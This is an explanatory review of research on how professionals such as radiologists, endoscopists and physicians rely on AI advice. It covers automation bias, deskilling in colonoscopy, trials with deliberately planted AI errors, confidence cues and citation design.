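Radiologists who judge their own accuracy well seem to gain more from AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same data and measured the gap between each radiologist's average confidence and average accuracy without AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those with a smaller gap improved more. A gap one standard deviation smaller was associated with about half a percentage point of extra improvement. That is about as large as the average improvement across the 15 findings in this analysis, where accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. The link was weaker, and could be due to chance, in several of Martin's alternative analyses.

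Even a radiologist whose confidence perfectly matches her accuracy may be bad at choosing when to consult AI. If she is 90% confident about every X-ray and right about 90% of them, she can't use her confidence to tell which ones she got wrong.

Professionals who are overconfident will ask for help too seldom. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found in a fact-checking experiment that people gave AI predictions too little weight, more because they overrated their own information than because they underrated the AI. Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident.

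### Three departments, three responses to disagreement

A professional gains little from opening an AI tool if she can't work out what to do when its result differs from her own judgement. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports on ten months of observing 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital, starting in January 2019. Radiologists in three departments used AI tools to look for lung cancer and breast cancer and to assess the maturity of children's bones. They made their own judgement first, then opened the AI's result. In all three departments, the result differed from theirs in most of the observed cases, and none of the tools gave a reason.

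The lung radiologists investigated these disagreements by enlarging the area the AI had marked, scrolling through the neighbouring images, changing the contrast and comparing earlier scans. Sometimes they added a nodule they had missed, and sometimes they found that the AI had marked normal bone. One radiologist said the tool was "worth the extra time". When the tool stopped working one afternoon, another put a case aside and phoned a technician to ask for the result.

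The breast radiologists usually glanced at the area the tool had marked and dismissed it. They each assessed more than 100 patients a day, averaging under three minutes per case. Their hardest task was deciding whether an abnormality was cancer, but the tool only marked places to look. The lung radiologists worried more about overlooking a nodule, so the marks were more useful to them.

To estimate bone age, radiologists compared an X-ray of the child's hand with standard images in a textbook, one for each year of age. The AI gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months, which the radiologists could not check against yearly images. They looked at the same X-ray and textbook again, and rarely changed their minds.

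The contrast suggests that professionals make better use of a second opinion when it addresses what they are unsure about, and when they have the time and evidence to check it. Lebovitz and colleagues did not have the patients' long-term outcomes, so they could not tell whether the breast radiologists were wrong to ignore the AI. Those radiologists may have learned from hundreds of unhelpful marks that checking each one was a waste of time.

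Habits can also change with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged at first and 12% by the second year, though some individuals still rejected half. They may have learned which flags to believe or started checking less carefully. Patient deaths did not change, but that measure is too crude to distinguish between these explanations.

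### When a fixed rule does better than choice

Choosing case by case whether to consult AI is most valuable when the professional has information the AI lacks and can tell when she is unsure. For example, a doctor who knows that a patient has had a cough for three weeks can use AI for a second opinion on a doubtful X-ray and read an obvious one without it.

But professionals won't ask for help with a mistake they don't suspect. The 204 cancers that German radiologists diagnosed after accepting an alert were all in examinations that one of them had just judged normal. A second reader might have caught some of these cancers, but a tool that clinicians have to open, like the first version of Penda's tool, probably would have caught few.

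Letting radiologists use ordinary software may also have left some cancers undetected. In the group without AI, 3,140 examinations scored high enough for an alert, but radiologists were not shown one. If alerts had led to cancer diagnoses as often as they did for the 3,959 high-scoring examinations in the AI group, radiologists would have found about 160 more cancers. The real number is probably lower, because some radiologists switched to ordinary software for examinations that already looked suspicious.

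These alerts helped confident radiologists, but AI predictions made confident radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment less accurate. This is probably because the experiment showed them every prediction, including uncertain ones, while the German viewer showed alerts only for very high scores, in fewer than 1% of examinations. Such a high threshold also limits false alarms, which are common with rare diseases. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group.

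A fixed rule can also decide who handles a case. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide chest X-rays between the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with AI. They assigned most cases to the AI or a radiologist alone, because radiologists were so poor at combining the AI's predictions with their own evidence. In the fact-checking experiment, the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give the rest to people. Showing those people the AI's prediction as well added almost nothing. A 2025 press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes a similar proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the chest X-ray experiment, and Eric Topol. They want AI and radiologists to have separate roles, after careful clinical testing.

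Eisemann and colleagues estimated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged normal. Radiologists would have read 57% fewer examinations and recalled 15% fewer women than without AI, while finding 16.7% more cancers. But they would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found despite the tag.

Keeping a radiologist in the process may offer less protection than it seems to. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment in which the share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that nothing was there. Eye tracking showed that they also looked less closely at the images. A radiologist who hurries through a list of exams the AI has tagged as normal could make the same mistake.

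Deployers also have to check that a rule works on their own patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography AI at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service. Data from these sites differed enough from the earlier test data that the researchers had to reset the thresholds. If a hospital uses a threshold set elsewhere to decide which mammograms no radiologist will read, it could miss cancers without anyone having made a choice about those patients.

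## Over-reliance when consulting the AI is optional

Professionals who are free to ignore an AI tool can still accept its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tests how much this happens among doctors who have learned about AI's faults and do not have to consult the tool.

### Wrong advice in three cases out of six

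The trial took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to judge their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose the patients in six vignettes (short written cases). For each case, they could consult a ChatGPT-4o recommendation as well as the usual medical references.

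Half of the physicians, chosen at random, had access to ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. Three doctors who didn't know which group each physician was in then scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Advice wrong in three cases | Adjusted difference |
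|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The true difference in the accuracy score is plausibly between 8 and 20 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Since some physicians did not look at the advice, and half of the advice was right even in the second group, reading a wrong recommendation probably lowered scores by more than the average difference.

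A physician could have avoided the errors by not opening the advice, but she could not know beforehand which three recommendations were wrong. Her training didn't fully protect her either. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether warning cues would help.

### The missing group without AI

The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it shows how much worse physicians did with wrong advice than with right advice, but not whether access to ChatGPT made them better or worse overall. The flawed advice lowered their average score if they would have scored 80% on their own, but not if they would have scored 70%.

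The net effect of a tool depends on how often it is wrong:

net effect = (1 − e) × gain from right advice − e × loss from wrong advice

Suppose right advice raises a doctor's chance of a correct diagnosis by 10 percentage points compared with working alone, and wrong advice lowers it by 30. If half the advice is wrong, as it was for one group in Qazi and colleagues' trial, she loses 10 points on average. If only 5% is wrong, she gains 8. She breaks even when a quarter of it is wrong. The trial's design can estimate only the combined effect of the gain and the loss, so nobody can calculate the actual break-even point from its results.

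In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out a similar gap. Every physician in the trial had taken the training, so the results show that the training did not prevent the harm, but they don't show whether it reduced the harm.

A 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, did include a group without AI. Fifty physicians worked through complex cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. These physicians seem to have had the opposite problem from those in Pakistan, since they gained little from a model that was usually right. They may have written poor questions or dismissed answers that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test why.

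Doctors may also rely on AI less in real consultations than in tests. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients in which the researchers looked for signs that physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but a few serious errors would hardly show up in a comparison of all the notes, and the researchers had not planted any errors for physicians to catch.

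### When advice deserves more checking

In response to the Pakistani trial by Qazi and colleagues, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong advice from a colleague also misleads doctors. An earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues supports this. According to Sánchez, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy in that experiment by about the same amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. The Pakistani trial may therefore have measured how readily doctors take advice in general, rather than a special weakness for advice from machines.

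Deployers would still have reason to worry, because a faulty tool can give the same wrong answer in every clinic that uses it, whereas a consultant who misunderstands a disease misleads only the colleagues who ask her.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also argue that how closely a professional should check an AI's answers depends on how accurate the AI is compared with her, and on whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose a doctor and her tool each answer 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 18 questions, and each is right about nine of them, so she should look closely at all 18. If she answers only 70 correctly and the tool still answers 90, they disagree on 34 questions and the tool is right about 27 of them, so she needs a good reason to overrule it. But if she and the tool get the same 10 questions wrong, they never disagree, and comparing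 their answers won't reveal those errors.

Together, the two considerations give four zones, each of which calls for a different kind of checking.

In one zone, the AI is clearly more accurate than the professional. Sánchez describes a system that examines retinal images for eye damage caused by diabetes. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the other patients, without a specialist checking its results. A family doctor with no training in reading retinal images would probably add more errors than she removed by overruling it. According to Medical Economics, a *JAMA* essay argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.

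In other cases, the professional is more accurate than the AI. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model to warn of sepsis. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. A doctor should examine the patient before acting on such an alert, and should not feel reassured when there is no alert.

In other settings, the professional and the AI are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. Breast screening is probably close to this. In the German programme, radiologists and the AI each caught cancers the other missed, so spending time on their disagreements is likely to be worthwhile.

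In the remaining zone, the professional and the AI make the same mistakes. Suppose a doctor and a language model both read a referral letter that wrongly says the patient takes no medicines. Both attribute the dizziness to an ear infection, but a blood pressure drug is causing it. The doctor needs new information, which she could get by asking the patient what medicines they take. Rereading the AI's answer won't help, however sceptical she is.

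This scheme is more sensible than telling everyone to be equally suspicious of all AI. But a professional can follow it only if she knows which zone a case is in, and the same tool can be in different zones for different patients or doctors. A deployer could help by comparing the tool's errors with those of its own staff for each main type of case. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's argument also doesn't excuse the errors in the Pakistani trial, where doctors had no such figures and could rely only on their own medical knowledge.

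### How far experience protects

Researchers had found over-reliance among specialists before language models came into wide use. In an experiment published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results for radiologists with different amounts of experience.

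| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still gave the wrong rating in more than half of those cases. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in everyday screening, because 30% of the later suggestions were wrong and the ratings didn't affect any patient's care. It also tested only suggestions that appeared automatically, and a very experienced radiologist might not have asked for one if given the choice.

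A more recent study suggests that experience can help people resist bad advice but also keep them from using good advice. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians and trainees whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. Each read the records of four real children, two of them with a tool that underlined behaviour relevant to autism and suggested a diagnosis. The researchers assigned the tool to particular cases, so its use was not optional.

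| | Right decisions when the tool was right | Right decisions when the tool was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Still in medical training | 11 of 16 (69%) | 0 of 4 |
| Completed medical training | 9 of 16 (56%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

The split in the second column is striking, but it comes from only ten decisions. If training made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in 13. The trained clinicians' lower score when the tool was right could also be due to chance, or they may have rejected some good advice. Overall, people made the right decision in 57% of cases with the tool and 67% without it, a difference that could also be due to chance.

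One child's record shows how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence a decision. The researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism, but the tool suggested that the child did not. Three of the four trainees who read this record without the tool made the right decision, while neither of the two who had the tool did. On average, participants were about as confident in their decisions when the tool was wrong as when it was right.

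Leroy and colleagues also cite a study of wound diagnosis in which certified training and experience as a physician reduced but did not eliminate agreement with incorrect AI advice. Experienced people may resist bad advice because they recognise the error, or because they pay less attention to advice of any kind, as the national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' experiments seem to have done.

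A deployer should therefore be careful about leaving it to senior staff to catch the AI's errors. They probably catch more errors than trainees do, but they will still miss some. They also depend on skills they developed by working without AI, and those skills may fade.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. Software can help by marking possible growths on the screen as the camera moves.

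*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software then switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so doctors did not choose when to use it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction to give doctors time to get used to the software.

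The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the researchers told The Hospitalist they had expected experienced clinicians to be less affected.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. In another experiment, people's eyes moved less across the image when AI helped them look for growths. If this explains the result, the doctors may have lost a habit of attention more than an ability. A habit might return sooner, but patients examined before it did would be no better off.

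### Objections to the Polish study

The study compared two periods, and the arrival of AI was not the only change between them. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, considers differences between the two groups of patients a major concern. She also notes that the study didn't record how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find.

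The centres were also much busier in the second period. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have had less time or energy for each patient, or the patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas.

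The results with AI are another reason for doubt. On days when the software was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%. The difference could be due to chance, but it could also be because the second group of patients had fewer adenomas, which would be expected to lower the rate with and without AI. A loss of skill could also produce this pattern if the software made up for only part of that loss.

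It is also unclear how much harm patients suffered. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, was almost the same in both periods. Doctors found cancer in six patients in the first period and eight in the second.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, accept the finding but question what it means. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and give more attention to others. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. In their view, this "skill reallocation" becomes unsafe only if an institution doesn't preserve the skills people need when the tool is absent or wrong.

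This argument is fair in principle, but Budzyń and colleagues did not measure whether the Polish doctors improved at anything else. In a reply to the letter, the Polish team described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

### What later studies found

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study counted the examinations in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more. These growths are easier to record than adenomas because they don't require a laboratory test.

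| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths while they had AI. After the AI was gone, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that doctors neither gained nor lost skill, but their margin of error includes a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. Two of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase. Others may have improved through ordinary practice over the two years, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

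The two studies also differ in that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors used it on some days and not on others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after the AI is removed. If so, the Polish study is more relevant to optional use, because a professional who uses a tool for only some cases never stops using it altogether.

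A longer Japanese study covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). On examinations without AI, doctors with high detection rates continued to improve, and those with low rates did not change significantly. This is evidence against a general decline, though three more years of practice may again have offset some loss of skill.

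Some evidence suggests that AI can even help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies than those who trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could explain the result.

Together, the studies make a large, lasting loss of colonoscopy skill over a few years look unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller or temporary loss. They provide little evidence about skills such as legal research or diagnosis from a conversation, where a language model may replace much more of the professional's thinking than software that draws a box around a growth does.

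### Why lost skill makes a free choice hard to reverse

A professional has to notice an AI's mistake before overriding it. Suppose a tool wrongly clears 10 scans, and a radiologist would have found the problem on 7 of them without it. If she trusts her own reading, she accepts 3 of the tool's errors. If her skill fades until she would find only 4, she accepts 6, even though the tool is no worse and she can still reject its answers.

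Her deployer might not realise that anything is wrong, because her override rate would fall, just as it would if the tool had improved.

A policy that lets professionals overrule a tool is of little use if they can no longer tell when to do so. Duke Health's *Comment* describes four conditions for meaningful oversight of medical AI: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. A hospital can grant time and authority through policy, but it can't use policy to restore a clinician's lost skill at judging when the tool is wrong.

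Lost skill also makes it more harmful to stop using the tool. Suppose an endoscopist finds adenomas in 28 of 100 patients on her own and 32 with AI. If she declines to use it, four patients leave with an adenoma she would have found with AI. After a year of regular use, she still finds adenomas in 32 patients with AI but only 22 without it. Declining now leaves 10 such patients instead of four, so a conscientious doctor may feel she has no choice but to use the tool, even though nobody has ordered her to.

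The tool would also seem more effective than it is. A hospital that compared her work with and without AI in the second year would credit the software with 10 extra patients per 100, but the gain over her old way of working is four. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility about earlier randomised trials, in which doctors' performance without AI may have suffered because they were using it for other patients.

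Choosing not to use the tool becomes even harder when a whole department depends on it. New doctors may never have worked without it, and the older doctors who could teach them will retire. If the vendor then raises its price, or an update makes the software worse, the hospital can't simply go back to its old way of working.

van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and measure performance with and without it separately. Sánchez makes a similar proposal but warns that nobody yet knows how often to test people or how large a change such tests could detect. The numbers needed are large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need about 800 colonoscopies without AI in each of the two periods it compared. That is about as many as all four Polish centres did in the three months before AI arrived,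 so such an audit could reveal a decline across a large department but seldom in one doctor.

A hospital therefore needs to start measuring doctors' skill before it introduces a tool, because it can't reconstruct the original level afterwards. It could also test doctors on recorded examinations in which experts have already identified every growth. A few hundred short recordings would give each doctor far more chances to find or miss a growth than a few weeks of ordinary work, and no patient would have to go without AI for the test.

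## Information and interface design that help professionals judge AI advice

A professional is more likely to catch an AI tool's mistakes if she knows where it tends to make them. She needs some of this information before she decides to use the tool, and some only when she is judging a particular answer.

### What to know before choosing a tool and when it answers

Suppose a hospital offers its radiologists a tool that flags bleeding on head scans. A radiologist has the same four questions when deciding whether to use the tool as when it flags a scan, but she needs different answers in each case.

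| Question | Before she chooses the tool | When the tool gives its answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is it for? | It looks for fresh bleeding on adults' scans. | Whether this patient and this scan fit that purpose |
| How often is it wrong? | Its rates of false alarms and missed bleeds among the hospital's own patients | The rates for cases like this one |
| What does it leave out? | It doesn't use the patient's history or earlier scans. | Whether a blurred or missing image affected this result |
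| Who answers for the result? | The radiologist signs the report, and the hospital monitors the tool. | How to reject the answer and whom to tell about an error |

The error rates take the most work to provide, because the hospital has to measure them on its own patients. The experiments with mock jurors suggest that these rates may also help the radiologist in court.

An average error rate can hide the cases where a tool is least reliable. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), Vicente and Matute asked 175 university students to classify tissue samples for an invented disease by whether they had more dark cells or more light ones. An AI suggested an answer for the first 60 samples and was wrong on 10 of them, an average error rate of 17%. Those 10 were the only samples of the 60 with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, so the AI's error rate on that mix was 100%.

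The researchers told one group of students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and gave a third no figure. In the second half of the samples with AI advice, students told "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors on the misleading samples than students given no figure. Vicente and Matute conclude that a deployer should stress the AI's risk of error more than its accuracy. The evidence for this is weak, because the two groups given figures did not differ significantly.

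Afterwards, the students who had received no figure estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, which was more accurate than either of the other groups' estimates. Yet they had followed its wrong advice most often. Knowing which samples the AI got wrong would probably have helped them more than knowing its overall error rate.

A general warning that AI can make errors and be biased gave some protection in two further experiments. But in the last one, people given both the warning and the AI's advice still made more errors than people who worked alone. The task was easy enough to do well without help, so this result may not apply to a doctor with a difficult case.

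### A traffic light for each recommendation

A warning that appears on every case doesn't help a doctor identify which answer to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a more specific warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the 2026 follow-up to their first trial in Pakistan. The 72 physicians, all of whom had received AI training, worked through six vignettes and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations.

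About half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second was a percentage and a coloured light for each case. To produce these, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. According to the trial's registry entry, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

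Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, though the true difference could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. Because the same physicians saw both cues, the trial can't show which one helped.

The benefit may be smaller in a clinic, where far fewer than half of the recommendations are likely to contain a serious error. Because green requires a perfect score, many sound recommendations there would probably get an orange light. Doctors might then learn to ignore orange, just as radiologists learn to discount an alarm that is usually false.

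### When the checking models share the mistake

The traffic light works only if at least one of the models detects the error. Detection was probably easier in the trial than it would be in practice, because people had planted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was rating advice that it might never have given. Its ratings are less likely to expose its own mistakes.

The other two models may also miss the mistake. If ChatGPT gives 100 wrong recommendations and each of the other models fails to flag 20 of them, the number that reach the doctor without any warning depends on whether the two models miss the same ones. It is about four if their misses are unrelated, but 20 if they are identical.

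Different AI models tend to make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

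*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even larger overlap on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a lawyer who saw only the vote would not have known which model to believe.

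Asking one model the same question repeatedly does not help much either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Ding analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions. When GPT-4.1, an older model, gave the same answer to a science question at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases.

An average can also hide the rating of the one model that is right. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%. If two models rate a wrong recommendation at 100% and the third rates it at 75%, the average is about 92% and the light is orange, as it would be for many sound recommendations. A deployer could show the lowest rating next to the average, and could also add a check that doesn't depend on a language model, such as a database of drug interactions.

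If all three models make the same error, the doctor sees a green light on wrong advice and may check it less carefully than she would with no light. The trial's planted errors were a poor test of this danger, so a deployer should test such a system on mistakes the model has actually made.

### Confidence scores and a misleading fall in overrides

Many tools show a confidence score with each answer. The score is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of answers scored at 80% are right.

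People respond to a confidence score even when it carries no information. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues asked 208 members of the public to judge eight claims with help from an AI fact-checker. Participants used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when its stated certainty was high and 47% of the time when it was low. The researchers had chosen the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were wrong as often as the others.

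Professionals may respond in the same way. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of breast cancer screening in which high confidence scores increased clinicians' trust but led them to over-rely on the AI. Low scores made clinicians slower and more cautious.

Their own study appears to show that better use of confidence scores can greatly increase clinicians' acceptance of AI. The override rate fell from 87.64% to 33.29%. However, no clinician overrode anything. A language model produced diagnoses for 6,689 cardiovascular cases from old hospital records, and a formula determined which of them counted as overridden. When the model had rated the clarity of its own reasoning as moderate, the formula was:

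score = 0.6 × confidence + 0.3 × similarity + 0.1 × length

Similarity measures how close the AI's diagnosis is to the one in the patient's record. The length term favours diagnoses of 30 to 100 characters. A diagnosis with a score below 0.65 counted as an override.

Suppose a diagnosis has a confidence of 0.8, a similarity of 0.4 and a length score of 1. Its total is 0.48 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.70, so it counts as accepted. With a threshold of 0.75, the same diagnosis would count as an override. The override rate fell as the researchers adjusted the weights and thresholds in stages and refined the model, so the fall doesn't show that any doctor trusted the AI more.

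The formula has two further problems. It gives confidence the most weight, so it predictably rejected almost none of the diagnoses with very high confidence. It also requires the correct diagnosis in advance, so a hospital could not use it on a new patient.

Even if real doctors had made these decisions, a lower override rate would not show that the decisions were better, because the doctors might have accepted more wrong diagnoses.

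### Why explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive

Explanations are supposed to help people find the flaw in a bad recommendation. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. They asked 200 people online to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, with advice from an AI designed to be wrong half of the time. About half of the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer.

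Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it transparent tended to think it more competent and to hold it more responsible for the outcome, and people with either view more often gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. But among people with similar trust in the AI and similar views about its responsibility, those who found it more transparent followed wrong advice less often, and this link was weaker. Perhaps they understood the AI well enough to notice some errors.

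This is only modest evidence that explanations cause over-reliance. The study assigned explanations at random, but the correlation between seeing them and following wrong advice was just 0.105, which could be due to chance. The stronger links involve attitudes that participants reported after the task. Someone who had followed the AI might have called it clear and competent to justify doing so.

Other experiments give more reason to doubt that explanations protect people from bad AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided.

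An explanation should make the answer quicker to check. If a tool marks a clause as void and cites the relevant section of a statute, a lawyer can read that section in a minute. A radiologist who sees that image texture contributed 30% of a cancer score learns something about the software but has no easy way to test whether the patient has cancer.

### Giving people the evidence

The fact-checking experiment compared explanations with the evidence behind them. Participants saw the AI's verdict on each claim and how certain it was. One claim was that wind turbines never generate as much energy as it takes to build them. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read why the AI was more or less certain, and a third got no explanation. Everyone could open the two documents behind the verdict without leaving the page. They then chose either to use the verdict or to ask for more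 research.

Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference to these rates. They reported relying on the documents in 68% of their decisions and on the explanation in 52%. In the group without explanations, 83% opened all of the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. People who get a convincing summary may feel less need to read the source.

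All the groups had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much over-reliance the documents prevented. It does suggest that evidence should be easy to reach. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside sources, whereas 64% of the participants in this experiment opened both documents for every claim.

A caseworker with 30 files on her desk would probably open fewer documents than the study's participants did. Documents can also mislead people. Some participants found documents with statistics more credible, even though the researchers had hidden the publishers' names.

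### Citations that only seem to support the answer

Language models can also cite sources for their answers, but a doctor can read a source and still draw the wrong conclusion. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 questions each. They first answered on their own, then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines and textbooks. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer before keeping or changing their own.

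Participants' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they reconsidered their answers with the model. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Part of the gain may have come from thinking about each question twice, since no group reconsidered its answers without the model.

Whether physicians resisted wrong advice depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported it.

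| | No citation seemed to support the model | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: changed to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The physicians saw support for the model's wrong answer in almost half of the 48 decisions in the bottom row. A passage can discuss the right disease and the right drug without showing that the answer is correct. However, the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so a physician who already found the model's answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it in the text.

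Chanda and colleagues suggest testing three changes to the software. It could warn the doctor when its search found little relevant material, distinguish sources that establish the answer from those that only cover the same subject, and require a specific check before she changes her answer. A deployer can take a simpler step now by having its own experts read a sample of the tool's citations and count how many prove the claims they are cited for.

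### How a model expresses doubt and shows its reasoning

A language model's wording may also affect how much people rely on its answers. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which people over-relied less on answers that began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Many people suspect that fluent, assured prose makes automation bias worse. Sánchez considers this plausible but notes that none of the studies he reviewed tested it directly.

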